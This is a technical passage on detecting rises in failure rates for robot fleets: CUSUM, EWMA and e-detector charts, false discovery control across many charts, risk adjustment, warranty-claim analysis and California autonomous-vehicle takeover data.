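A betting argument gives a lower bound on the CUSUM's average time to a false alarm. Suppose a gambler stakes a new dollar every week on the rate having doubled, and leaves all earlier stakes and winnings in play. A week with x events multiplies the money in play by the likelihood ratio, 2ˣe⁻⁴. While the true rate is four events a week, this multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler's expected holdings equal the number of dollars staked, one for each week. If the gambler stops on first reaching 1,024 dollars, the average wait must therefore be at least 1,024 weeks. The CUSUM tracks only the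 most successful of these weekly bets, which can't reach 1,024 dollars before the total does, so its average time to a false alarm at that threshold is also at least 1,024 weeks.

The bound is conservative because the sum usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it. The actual average is probably several thousand weeks. A maker can get a more precise figure by simulating the chart or using Knoth's routine *pois.cusum.arl*, which calculates Poisson CUSUM run lengths with a Markov chain. A false alarm can still come early, but by the betting argument, the chance of one in the first year is at most 52/1,024, or about 5%.

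After the rate doubles, the score averages 8 − 5.77, or 2.23 a week, so the CUSUM reaches its limit of 10 in roughly 4.5 weeks (10 / 2.23). The delay is closer to five weeks if the chart is at zero when the change happens, again because of the jump past the limit. A Shewhart chart with as few false alarms as the CUSUM would have to signal only at 13 or more events in a week, and would take about 16 weeks to catch the doubling.

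Halme and Koivunen explain that no other chart with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay, but this holds only for the two rates used in the design. If the rate rises from four to six, the average score is only 0.23 a week and the delay is around 20 weeks. A maker worried about smaller changes would use a smaller allowance and accept a longer delay for large ones.

A mistaken baseline does more damage. If the chart assumes four events a week but the true normal rate is five, the average time to a false alarm falls from several thousand weeks to under 200. Estimating the baseline to within 5% takes about 400 events, or nearly two years of data at four a week.

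To detect improvement, the maker can run a second sum in the other direction. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the two-sided form that hospitals use. To detect a fall from four events a week to two, the sum adds 2.89 minus the count each week. With the same limit of 10, it takes about 11 weeks to signal, because quiet weeks provide less information than busy ones.

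The other common chart that combines past and current counts is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Each week the analyst might multiply the old average by 0.8 and add 0.2 times the new count, so that older weeks gradually lose influence. At a steady rate of four events a week, this average has a standard deviation of 0.67, which puts the upper three-sigma limit at 6. Starting from 4, the average passes that limit in week 7 of the invented record, two weeks before the CUSUM signals, but an EWMA with this limit also gives false alarms more often than the CUSUM. Neuburger and colleagues compared Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts on clinical outcomes. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* reports that each had strengths for different changes in the rate, and that the CUSUM quickly identified problems that increased adverse events.

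### A thousand charts at once

A single chart for the whole fleet can hide a serious fault that occurs in only one condition. Suppose the fleet averages 4 events a week, of which 1%, or 0.04 a week, occur in construction zones. If a new release raises the construction-zone rate to 2 a week, the fleet's total rises to 5.96, and the fleet-wide CUSUM takes about 20 weeks to signal. A chart restricted to construction zones and designed to detect such a large increase would signal within about two weeks.

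The maker needs many charts because nobody knows in advance under which conditions a policy will fail. Ten cities, ten kinds of road or weather and ten kinds of error make 1,000 combinations. In manufacturing, the number of CUSUMs run in parallel on warranty data "can easily reach 100,000" (Yashchin, 2010, *Computational and Monte-Carlo Aspects of Systems for Monitoring Reliability Data*).

If each of 1,000 charts is guaranteed to average at least 1,024 weeks between false alarms, the set can produce up to about one false alarm a week. An engineering team could investigate that many, but it might stop taking alarms seriously after a year or two. Raising every chart's limit from 10 to 20 makes the guaranteed average run length about 1,000 times longer, which keeps the whole set to at most about one false alarm per 1,000 weeks. It also increases the delay in detecting a doubling from 4.5 to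 9 weeks.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. This rate is the expected share of false alarms among the conditions the maker flags. At a rate of 10%, about two of 20 flagged conditions would be expected to be false alarms. Many teams would accept that, because the other 18 investigations are worthwhile.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that controlling the false discovery rate is awkward for charts that run indefinitely. Any set of charts with a finite average run length will eventually give a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the maker acts on the first alarm, everything that alarm flags is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%, even if the alarm took 10,000 weeks to occur.

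Their solution is to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call "error over patience". A maker chooses a level α, and the false discovery rate when it stops to act is at most α times the average number of weeks it has been watching. For a 10% rate over a year, α is 0.1/52. The rule works as follows:

1. Convert each chart's sum S to 2ˢ, its evidence on the gambler's dollar scale.
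2. Rank the K charts from the most evidence to the least.
3. Find the largest r for which the chart in position r has evidence of at least K/(αr), and flag the top r charts.

The rule requires less evidence as more charts show signs of trouble. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 charts, each with an expected count of four events a week.

| Rule | CUSUM needed | Approximate delay for a doubling |
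|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10 | 4.5 weeks |
| Higher limit on every chart | 20 | 9 weeks |
| False discovery rule, 1 chart flagged | 19 | 8.5 weeks |
| False discovery rule, 10 charts flagged | 15.7 | 7 weeks |
| False discovery rule, 100 charts flagged | 12.3 | 5.5 weeks |

The rule helps most when a bad release hurts performance under many conditions at once. It detects an isolated fault barely faster than raising every limit would.

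Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the approach on 100 simulated data streams. When nothing changed in 400 observations, charts that were not adjusted for the number of streams gave a false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for the false discovery rule. When half the streams changed, the unadjusted charts took an average of 68 observations to flag 80% of the changed streams, compared with 77 for the false discovery rule and 112 for a higher limit shared by all charts. In another test, where each count depended on the previous one, many changes in low-rate streams were still undetected 100 observations after they began.

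That last result matters for a maker deciding how finely to divide its fleet. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) point out in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that a hospital's volume and baseline failure probability both affect the results of such monitoring. For example, a hospital with seven patients and a failure rate of 1.25% will have no failures 92% of the time. If the odds of failure double, it will still have none 84% of the time. For a condition with 0.04 expected events a week, a chart with a limit of 10 would take about 450 weeks to reveal a doubling. Narrow charts can catch a fifty-fold increase in a rare condition but are nearly useless for detecting modest increases.

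If the maker only needs to know that something has gone wrong, it can pool the evidence from all the charts. One method adds up their sums and signals when the total is high. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled methods usually signalled sooner than methods that identify the affected streams. The best way of pooling depends on how widespread the fault is. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that methods designed for sparse changes were fastest when a single stream changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed. A bad release could affect one stream or many, so a maker might run one method suited to each case and divide its false-alarm allowance between them.

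### Allowing for harder routes and tasks

More events can also mean the robots had harder work. Surgeons raised this objection decades ago, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons are excellent. Stefan Steiner and colleagues responded with the risk-adjusted CUSUM, which compares each outcome with the patient's risk before surgery. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes an example of the data this method uses, the records of 6,994 heart operations at a UK centre between 1992 and 1998.

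Let pᵢ be the predicted probability that attempt i will fail, and suppose the chart should detect a doubling of the odds of failure. The score for the attempt, again in base-2 logarithms, is

- log₂(2/(1 + pᵢ)) if it fails
- −log₂(1 + pᵢ) if it succeeds

If a robot arm has a 0.1% risk of failing to pick up a cardboard box, a failure adds almost 1 and a success subtracts about 0.001. If it has a 20% risk of failing to pick up a transparent bottle, a failure adds 0.74 and a success subtracts 0.26. A failure therefore counts less, and a success counts more, when the arm is more likely to drop the object.

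The adjustment is even simpler for weekly counts. The allowance of 5.77 is 1.44 times the expected count of four, so the maker replaces four with the count it expects given that week's miles and conditions. If the fleet moves to busier streets and the expected count rises to seven, the allowance becomes 10.1, and a week with eight events scores −2.1 instead of +2.2. The same correction accounts for fleet growth. The guarantee of at least 1,024 weeks still holds as long as the expected counts are right, because the gambler's multiplier then still averages 1.

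Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the risk-adjusted CUSUM with the variable life-adjusted display, which hospitals widely use. The display plots a running total of the difference between expected and observed deaths. It is easy to read, but the CUSUM detected changes much better in simulation. They recommend that hospitals that like the display keep it and run the CUSUM in the background to generate the signals.

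A risk model for a fleet needs more care than one for surgery because a car's logs include the outputs of the policy being monitored, whereas surgical risk scores use facts about the patient that exist before the operation. If the model predicts risk from the number of pedestrians the car detected, it will underestimate the risk on busy streets when a release misses pedestrians. If it treats hard braking as a sign of difficult traffic, a release that brakes too late will raise its own expected count, which will hide some of its failures. The maker should adjust only for things the policy can't affect, such as the hour, the weather and the type of street. It also has to estimate those effects from past events, and at four a week there are only about 200 a year.

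### E-detectors

The 1,024-week guarantee assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution. Fleet counts often vary more than that distribution allows because the robots share software. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to obtain the same kind of guarantee from much weaker assumptions.

An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic M whose expected value, while nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations taken, no matter when the analyst chooses to stop. If the analyst signals when M reaches 1,024, the average run length is therefore at least 1,024. The betting argument is the same as before, except that the multiplier no longer has to be a likelihood ratio. It can be any nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 given everything that has happened so far.

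For the fleet, a simple choice is

L = (x + 1)/5

If the expected count is at most four whatever happened in earlier weeks, L averages at most (4 + 1)/5 = 1. The counts don't have to be Poisson, independent or identically distributed. The CUSUM form of the chart updates by Mₜ = L × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1). Shin and colleagues give a second form, Mₜ = L × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), which adds up all the gambler's bets instead of keeping only the largest. At the same limit, the second form always signals at least as early as the first and has the same guarantee.

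The weaker assumption makes detection slower. When the true rate is eight and the counts are Poisson, the base-2 logarithm of (x + 1)/5 averages 0.77 a week, compared with 2.23 for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Detecting a doubling therefore takes about 13 weeks instead of 4.5. A maker could run both charts, treating a signal from the Poisson CUSUM as a reason to look at the videos and a signal from the e-detector as stronger evidence that the average has risen.

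Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on the point differences in Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before any improvement. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the chart signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The example shows that a chart can work without a model of how the scores vary, but a single retrospective case with a well-known cause is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a fleet.

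An e-detector still needs an upper limit for the normal average. If winter weather alone raises the expected count from four to six, the chart will signal and the maker will find nothing wrong with the policy. Replacing the 5 in the formula with one plus the week's expected count adds risk adjustment, but errors in the risk model then affect the chart, as before. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to problems where the possible distributions are not divided beforehand into normal and changed ones. It provides detectors for several such problems, including bounded averages and a simple kind of dependence over time.

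### Charts on deployed AI

Medical researchers have also proposed control charts for AI. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals chart the performance of their algorithms and investigate signals together with the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. It starts with locked models, which don't change after installation, and so avoids the problem of a baseline that shifts with each update.

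*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies three-sigma limits to the images that enter a medical AI system. The method summarises each image as a list of numerical features, measures its distance from the average training image, and flags it if that distance falls outside limits calculated from the training data. This can reveal a new scanner or a different patient population before anyone knows whether the AI's answers are wrong.

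The same method would be harder to use on a robot's camera. If the distances followed a normal distribution, three-sigma limits would flag 0.27% of ordinary images. A camera that records ten images a second would produce about 100 such flags an hour, many of them in clusters because successive images are nearly identical. A policy can also succeed in scenes that look unfamiliar, as it did in the tests of robot failure detectors, so a chart of unfamiliar images would need a second chart of confirmed failures.

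Pan and colleagues fitted a trend in takeovers per mile to each company's monthly record, using 479 driverless-car takeovers that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Such a trend can show whether a company improved over two years, but not how soon a control chart would have caught a bad month. The main public records, such as California's takeover reports and Waymo's crash totals, don't include control limits or a stated false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the makers run such charts internally or how quickly those charts detect a change.

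## Warranty data: late reports, missing reports and production lots

A control chart treats last week's failure count as complete, but the robot maker may not learn of some of those failures for months. Makers of cars, computers and refrigerators have the same problem with warranty claims. A claim arrives some time after the failure, some failures never lead to a claim, and the maker may not know how many of its products are in use.

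Car makers were analysing warranty claims by computer in the 1960s. *Reliability Prediction From Warranty Data* (1966) describes how Ford used six months or less of claims to predict repair rates up to two and a half years ahead. Ford also compared problem rates between assembly plants, suppliers and months of production.

### What a claim record contains

A claim usually identifies the product, the repair date and the parts replaced, and includes a few words from the technician. The manufacturer then has to decide which failure it describes. Becker and Wallace's *Eighty Ways to Spell Refrigerator* reports that at Sub-Zero, a refrigerator company, a coordinator without technical training read each claim and chose from about 250 failure codes. Coordinators often chose the wrong code, or a general one that was easier to remember, so claims for the same fault were filed under several codes.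 Software that grouped claims by their wording had to handle 52 spellings of "compressor".

To calculate a failure rate, the maker also needs to know how many units it built in each period, when they went into use and which have had no claims.

### Production month against months in service

The standard layout has a row for each month of production and a column for each month in service. ReliaWiki's *Warranty Data Analysis* uses the name "Nevada chart" for a similar layout of shipments and returns. In the invented example below, a car maker builds 10,000 cars a month, and every car goes into service the month after it was built. Each entry in the table is the number of claims for failed coolant pumps up to the end of July.

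| Built in | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 27 | 21 |
| February | 11 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 17 | |
| March | 31 | 35 | 64 | 47 | | |
| April | 10 | 19 | 15 | | | |
| May | 16 | 11 | | | | |
| June | 9 | | | | | |

The maker received 9 claims in February and 120 in July. Much of the increase came from having six times as many cars in service.

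The table separates the other causes. March cars have about three times as many claims as other cars of the same age, which points to a bad lot. Claims also tend to rise from left to right, because pumps fail more often as they age. The high counts on the diagonal from 27 in the January row to 16 in the May row are all for claims made in June, when a heatwave made every pump work harder. A change in use affects cars of all ages at once, so it shows up along a diagonal.

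This works for a single bad month or heatwave, but steady trends are harder to separate. A car's production month plus its age in months gives the calendar month. If claims per car rise by 10% each calendar month, the table is the same as if each lot were 10% worse than the last and pumps failed 10% more often with each month of age. The analyst needs outside evidence, such as a laboratory test of how pumps age, to distinguish these explanations.

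### The Weibull failure curve

Engineers usually describe ageing with the Weibull distribution. Ye, Hong and Xie (2013), in *How Do Heterogeneities in Operating Environments Affect Field Failure Predictions*, give its failure rate at age t as

h(t) = (β/α) × (t/α)^(β−1)

Here α sets the time scale and β sets the shape. If β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, as it does when a few badly made units fail early. If β is 1, the rate is constant. If β is above 1, the rate rises, which indicates wear.

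The shape parameter β has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose 1% of a lot fails in its first year. By the end of the third year, about 1.7% will have failed if β is 0.5, 3% if it is 1, and 8.6% if it is 2.

Ye and colleagues show that harsh use of some units can also make a lot's failure rate fall, so a falling rate doesn't prove that some units were defective. Suppose half of a lot's pumps are in taxis, where 5% of the surviving pumps fail each month, and half are in private cars, where 0.5% do. The lot's failure rate starts at 2.75% a month and falls to about 1.6% after two years, although no pump's own risk has changed. The rate falls because the taxi pumps fail sooner, so private-car pumps make up a growing share of the survivors.

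### Correcting for late reports

Ye and Ng (2014), in *On Analysis of Incomplete Field Failure Data*, list late reporting among the common flaws of claims data, and cite a 1991 paper on it by Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Robinson. The basic correction divides the number of reported events by the share that should have been reported by now:

estimated events = reported events / share reported by now

If a maker has 12 reports from a period for which 60% should have arrived, the estimated total is 12/0.6 = 20 events. The correction also widens the exact 95% Poisson interval, from 6.2–21 for the 12 reports to about 10–35 for the total.

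Reducing a control chart's expected count is better than inflating the observed one. Suppose a fleet normally has four events a week and only 20% of the latest week's events have been reported. If one report has arrived, dividing by 0.2 would count it as five events. The maker should instead compare the one report with an expected count of 0.8. The CUSUM's allowance for that week shrinks in the same proportion, from 5.77 to 1.15.

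The maker has to use past delays to estimate what share of events has been reported so far, and recent events make those delays look too short. Suppose half of all events are reported within a week and the other half after eight weeks. For events from the past month, the maker has only the quick reports, so it might conclude that every report arrives within a week. It should measure delays on events old enough for the slow reports to have arrived, or use a statistical method that accounts for reports that haven't arrived yet.

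Reporting delays can also change. If better software raises the share of events reported so far from 60% to 80%, the maker will have 16 reports from 20 events. Dividing by the old 60% gives an estimate of 27 events, a false increase of a third. Sub-Zero estimated that automatic coding would shorten the time it took to define a problem by 64 days. Any delay correction based on the old process would be wrong after an improvement like that.

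### Unknown exposure

A manufacturer that sells through shops knows when it shipped a product but often not when a customer bought it. Suppose it ships 10,000 furnaces and receives 20 claims by spring. The failure rate is 0.2% if customers have bought all the furnaces, but 0.5% if they have bought only 4,000.

A returned furnace comes with a sale date. One without a claim may be working in somebody's house or still sitting in a warehouse. Ye and Ng estimate the sale dates and lifetimes together:

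1. Start with a guess at how long units wait to be sold and how long they last.
2. For each unit without a claim, draw a sale date and a lifetime at random, and redraw if that pair would already have led to a claim.
3. Re-estimate both distributions as if the drawn values were real.
4. Repeat. Ye and Ng suggest discarding the first 100 rounds and averaging the next 1,000.

In simulations with batches of 200 units, this method gave much smaller errors than an earlier method of filling in the missing dates. But its basic form assumes that every failure under warranty produces a claim immediately, so it doesn't account for late or missing reports.

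A maker that knows the sale date may still not know how much the customer uses the product. Ye and colleagues cite a consumer survey in which 14% of washer-dryers doing one to four loads a week had a warranty claim, compared with 25% of those doing more than eight. The heavily used machines were 1.8 times as likely to have a claim but did at least twice as many loads, so they were less reliable per month of ownership and more reliable per load.

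### Failures that nobody claims

Some failures never lead to a claim, so waiting longer won't reveal them. If a quarter of failures go unclaimed, the 20 events in the earlier example are only those that will eventually be reported, and the true total is about 27 (20/0.75). The maker can't estimate the unclaimed fraction from the claims, because a car with an unclaimed failure has the same record as a car that never failed. To estimate it, the maker has to survey owners or inspect a sample of cars.

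Comparisons between lots can still work if owners of every lot claim the same share of their failures. If that share is 75%, a lot with three times the failures still has three times the claims. But a change in the share can be mistaken for a change in the failure rate. Some customers hurry to claim just before the warranty expires, which can look like ageing. A news story about faulty pumps may prompt claims from owners of cars of all ages, which looks like the effect of a heatwave.

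Yashchin notes that for a machine with a three-year warranty, information about failures after that period is usually missing or unreliable. A maker therefore can't use warranty claims to monitor a part that starts to wear out in year four.

### Wu and Meeker's early-detection rule

In *Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases*, Wu and Meeker (2001) describe a procedure for flagging serious problems as early as possible and illustrate it with car warranty data. The procedure compares each production period's claims with a limit at each stage of service, so it can flag a bad lot while the lot is still new.

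For the pumps, such a rule works as follows:

1. Estimate the normal number of claims for each month in service from earlier lots. Here it is 10 in the first month, rising by two a month to 20 in the sixth, for a total of 90.
2. Choose the probability of falsely flagging a normal lot at any time during the six months, such as 1%.
3. Divide that allowance among the six months.
4. For each month, find the smallest claim count that a normal lot would reach with no more than that month's share of the probability, using the Poisson distribution.
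5. Flag a lot the first time it reaches its limit.

One of several ways to carry out the third step is to make each period's share proportional to its expected claims, as Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018) do in *A multi-stage risk-adjusted control chart for monitoring and early-warning of products*. They monitor all lots together, week by week, but their allocation also works within a single lot.

| Month in service | Expected claims | Share of the 1% allowance | Claims needed to signal | March lot |
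|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.11% | 22 | 31 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.13% | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.16% | 27 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.18% | 30 | 47 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.20% | 32 | |
| 6 | 20 | 0.22% | 35 | |

The March lot signals in its first month, and no other lot signals, even during the heatwave. Because claims come in whole numbers, the actual chance of a false alarm over six months is about 0.7%. Splitting the false-alarm allowance equally across the months would lower the first two limits by one claim each and raise the fifth by one. The split matters more when a product sells slowly and almost no claims are expected in the first month, because an equal split would then use a sixth of the allowance on a month that provides very little information.

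Smaller increases are harder to catch because each month's test uses only that month's data. If a lot had 50% more claims than normal, the rule would flag it within six months only about 56% of the time. A single test of the six-month total, with the same 1% allowance, would catch it about 97% of the time, but the maker would have to wait six months for the result.

### CUSUMs for claims

A CUSUM chart combines data from successive months without waiting for the last one. Dong and colleagues report that Lawless, Crowder and Lee proposed the chart for warranty claims to improve on earlier monitoring.

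Dong and colleagues compared their chart with a CUSUM on warranty claims from a Chinese car maker. A change in raw material had raised claims for one fault by about 20% from week 8. Their chart signalled after 16 weeks and the CUSUM after 23.

They also calculated how both charts would respond to simulated changes, and the results suggest that the CUSUM was poorly tuned. Each chart was designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm over 40 weeks. The CUSUM had a fixed limit, and its chance of a false alarm had already reached 4.6% by week 10, when the change had barely begun. After that, it was so insensitive that a 20% increase had only a 28% chance of causing a signal by week 40. A CUSUM whose allowance grew with the number of cars on the road might have done much better, so the comparison is weak evidence about CUSUMs in general.

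### Yashchin's system at IBM

At IBM's personal computer business, Yashchin's system ran a CUSUM along the production lots instead of along the calendar. For each lot i in order of date, it calculates

Sᵢ = max(0, γSᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ(Xᵢ − k))

Here Xᵢ is the lot's failure rate per 1,000 machine-months and wᵢ is the machine-months it has accumulated. The reference value k is about halfway between an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one. The factor γ, between 0.7 and 1, gradually reduces the influence of earlier lots. Each lot's score works out to its number of failures minus k times its machine-months, almost the same as the score of a Poisson CUSUM.

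If 1.5 pump claims per 1,000 car-months is acceptable and 3 is unacceptable, k is 2.25. By the end of July, the March cars have 177 claims in 40,000 car-months, so their score is 177 − 90 = 87. A month earlier, it was 130 − 67.5 = 62.5. The score rose even though the factory built no more March cars, because the existing ones kept failing.

On an ordinary control chart, by contrast, a point stays fixed once plotted. Because old points move with warranty data, Yashchin stopped using the average run length to measure false alarms. The system recalculates the whole sequence every week and flags a part if the highest S exceeds a limit. To set that limit, it simulates about 2,000 histories with an acceptable failure rate, using the machine-months each lot has actually accumulated, and picks a value that fewer than 1% of the histories exceed.

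Old lots can mask problems in new ones because they have far more machine-months. Yashchin therefore adds two tests that concentrate on recent lots. They apply only to parts still in production, because the maker can still keep bad ones from reaching customers. Li, Wang and colleagues address the same problem with a moving window that covers only recent production.

Dong and colleagues limited their chart to the first 20 weeks of sales and the first 20 weeks of service. They calculated that, for a part that wears out, halving both windows to 10 weeks raised the chance of catching a 20% increase by week 24 from 21% to 48%. By week 30 the shorter windows were no better, because they left the chart with fewer claims.

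The IBM system also uses a second CUSUM to detect wear-out, which tracks the estimated Weibull shape β for each month's production. It weights each month by its number of failures, because a large lot with two failures gives very little information about how the failure rate changes with age.

Yashchin reports no detection times or false-alarm counts, only favourable feedback from users. Some of the other evidence that such systems find problems sooner comes from people who sell them. In Warranty Week's *Warranty Webinar* (2005), a product manager at the software company SAS said problems could be found three to four months sooner. SAS had taken problems its customers already knew about and checked how early they could have been detected in the customers' old data. That is a reasonable way to measure delay, but a manufacturer would also need to know how many false alarms the system would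 have raised in the same period.

### From production months to releases

Most parts of this method have a counterpart in a robot fleet.

| Warranty data | Robot fleet |
|---|---|
| Production month | Release |
| Sale date | Date when a robot received the release |
| Months in service | Miles or attempts since the release |
| Claim | Incident ticket, police citation or customer complaint |
| Unclaimed failure | Event that nobody reported |
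| End of warranty | Arrival of the next release |

A car's production month never changes, but a robot may run a dozen releases in a year. Yashchin faced a similar problem with computers. The analyst arranges failures by the component's date to find a fault at a component supplier, and by the computer's ship date to find one at the assembly plant. A new version of an operating system can affect computers of every age, so Yashchin recommends arranging the failures by calendar date in that case.

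A robot maker can be more precise, because each robot's log records which release it was running when an event occurred. When Waymo sent out its construction-zone fix in June 2026, the update took about two weeks to reach every vehicle. During the rollout, vehicles with the old and new software drove in the same weather and traffic, so a difference between them would be less likely to come from a change in conditions. The maker should still keep a second table by hardware lot, in case the fault is in a batch of cameras.

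A program doesn't wear out the way a pump does, so if the age columns show a failure rate that rises with miles since the release, the cause is more likely to be worn sensors or changed surroundings.

Robots have their clearest advantage in exposure data. A car maker typically gets an odometer reading only when a car comes in for repair. Hong and Meeker, in *Warranty Prediction Based on Auxiliary Use-rate Information*, studied a product whose networked units reported how much customers used them, and explain why predictions based on use were better than those based on age alone. Hong, Zhang and Meeker (2018), in *Big Data and Reliability Applications*, describe sensor data that track in real time how a product operates and in what environment. A robotaxi operator has such data for every vehicle, including those that never fail, and doesn't need to guess sale dates or assume how far people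 drive.

Failures can still be reported late. Remote staff may open a ticket within minutes if a robot stops. But if it illegally passes a school bus and keeps driving, the first report may come from a police officer, or from a school district that reviews its camera footage weeks later.

Late reports can hide an increase in the event rate. Suppose an old release had one event per million miles, and a new one has 12 reported events after driving 4 million miles a week for three weeks. Dividing 12 events by 12 million miles gives the same rate as the old release. But if only 80% of events from the first week have been reported, 60% from the second and 20% from the third, the 12 events should be divided by 6.4 million miles (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2), which gives a corrected rate of 1.9 per million. If the new release were no worse than the old one, there would be only a 3% chance of 12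 or more reports.

Each source of reports needs its own correction for delay, because staff tickets arrive much sooner than citations. A release that makes fewer mistakes that staff notice but more that only outsiders see will look like an improvement for its first few weeks. Since makers replace releases often, those weeks may be most of its time on the road.

The maker also has to file each report under the date of the event. Suppose a fleet gets ten school-bus citations a week, each arriving six weeks after the event, and then an update fixes the fault. Ten citations a week will keep arriving for another six weeks, so a maker that counts them by arrival date will conclude that the update failed. The new release has no citations when they are counted by event date, but this doesn't yet show that the update worked, because no citation for that release could have arrived.

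The maker never hears about some events, but it can roughly estimate how many by comparing two independent sources. Suppose staff tickets record 30 events, outsiders report 20, and 12 events are on both lists. The tickets include 12 of the outsiders' 20 events, or 60%. If they also include 60% of all events, the total is 30/0.6 = 50, of which 38 are on at least one list and 12 are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is too low if some events are more likely than others to appear on both lists, as serious ones probably are.

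## Where shared, changing software breaks the statistical assumptions

Even a complete and prompt record of failures can mislead an analyst who makes the wrong assumptions about how failures arise. Control charts and warranty tables rest on four assumptions that suit manufactured parts fairly well:

1. Units differ from one another and fail independently.
2. The failure rate is steady until something changes it.
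3. A unit's risk of failing depends on its age.
4. A repair leaves the product no worse than it was.

Robots that share a policy can violate all four assumptions. Pumps from a batch with weak seals fail at different times because each pump has its own seal. But a road sign that confuses one robot will probably confuse any other robot on the same release that meets it in the same light. The next release then changes all the robots within days.

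### Takeovers in California, 2017–2019

The most useful public test of these assumptions comes from old data on cars with safety drivers. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed 479 takeovers that four companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports give the date of each takeover and the monthly mileage of each car.

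| Maker | Cars | Takeovers | Thousands of miles | Takeovers per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98 | 0.593 |

Their model gives car i a takeover rate on day t of

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of takeovers per 1,000 miles, which is the same for all of one maker's cars. If λ₀ is 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles a day should have a takeover about every 200 days.

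For λ₀, Hong and colleagues tried several reliability-growth curves, which software engineers use to describe how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs. The Musa–Okumoto curve is

λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

The rate starts at θ₂, and each expected failure lowers it by the same percentage, which θ₁ determines. Suppose a car drives 1,000 miles a day and starts with one takeover a day, and each takeover leads to a fix that cuts the rate by 1%. The rate halves after 100 days, but takes another 200 days to halve again and another 400 to halve a third time, because the failures that prompt fixes become less frequent.

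The Gompertz curve describes the cumulative number of takeovers for a car that drives 1,000 miles a day:

Λ₀(t) = θ₁ × (θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃)

θ₂ and θ₃ are both between 0 and 1. The curve can be S-shaped, so the takeover rate may rise before it falls, as it might if a company moved its tests to harder streets. This curve fitted the Waymo and Cruise data better than the other growth curves did. Waymo's published values (θ₁ = 102, θ₂ = 0.9975 and θ₃ = 0.162) imply a rate that starts at 0.076 per 1,000 miles, peaks at 0.094 after about eight months and ends at 0.056. Cruise's rate fell from 0.23 to 0.05, and Zoox's showed no trend.

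To test whether some cars were worse than others, Hong and colleagues added a "frailty" term:

λᵢ(t) = uᵢ × λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Each car has a fixed multiplier uᵢ, which follows a gamma distribution across cars with an average of 1 and a variance v. All the cars have the same rate if v is 0, while a v of 0.25 means that the standard deviation of their rates is 50% of the average. The estimates of v were 0.0001 or less for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and 0.02 for Zoox, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cars from the same maker seem to have had nearly the same failure rate, as expected of machines that run the same software.

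However, the test was not very sensitive, because Waymo's cars averaged only 1.8 takeovers each and Cruise's only 0.5. By a rough calculation, it would usually have missed differences of 20% between Waymo's cars, though probably not differences of 50%. Pony AI's result is particularly hard to interpret because all its takeovers in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day. The model treats this as a period when the whole fleet had a high takeover rate, but those two cars may have performed worse than the others or driven harder routes.

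A maker can check its own fleet for bad units by counting pairs of events on the same robot. Suppose 3,000 equally used robots have 200 events in a year. Those events form 19,900 pairs. If events strike robots at random, each pair has a 1 in 3,000 chance of involving the same robot, so the maker should expect about seven such pairs. Thirty would suggest a problem with particular robots, such as misaligned cameras.

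### Months that differed by more than chance

The monthly trends that Pan and colleagues fitted to the same takeovers assume a steady percentage change in each maker's rate. To check the fit, they compared each month's count yₜ with the count μₜ that the trend predicted:

D = Σ[(yₜ − μₜ)² / μₜ] / (number of months − 2)

Subtracting 2 accounts for the two numbers that define the trend. D should be close to 1 for Poisson counts, because their variance equals their mean. A value well above 1 indicates overdispersion, which is more variation than independent events at the predicted rate would produce. Cruise's D was 1.09 and Zoox's 1.12, but Waymo's was 2.03 and Pony AI's 2.99. Over 24 months, chance alone would produce a value as high as Waymo's about 0.3% of the time. Pony AI's figure is less reliable because the company averaged fewer than two takeovers a month.

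Overdispersion makes any trend less certain, so the usual correction multiplies the trend's standard error by √D. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2.1% a month. Without the correction, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4% to roughly no change, which is weak evidence of improvement. With it, the interval widens to between a fall of 5% and a rise of 1%, and Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress. Cruise's monthly fall of 7% and Pony AI's of 14% remain statistically significant after the correction.

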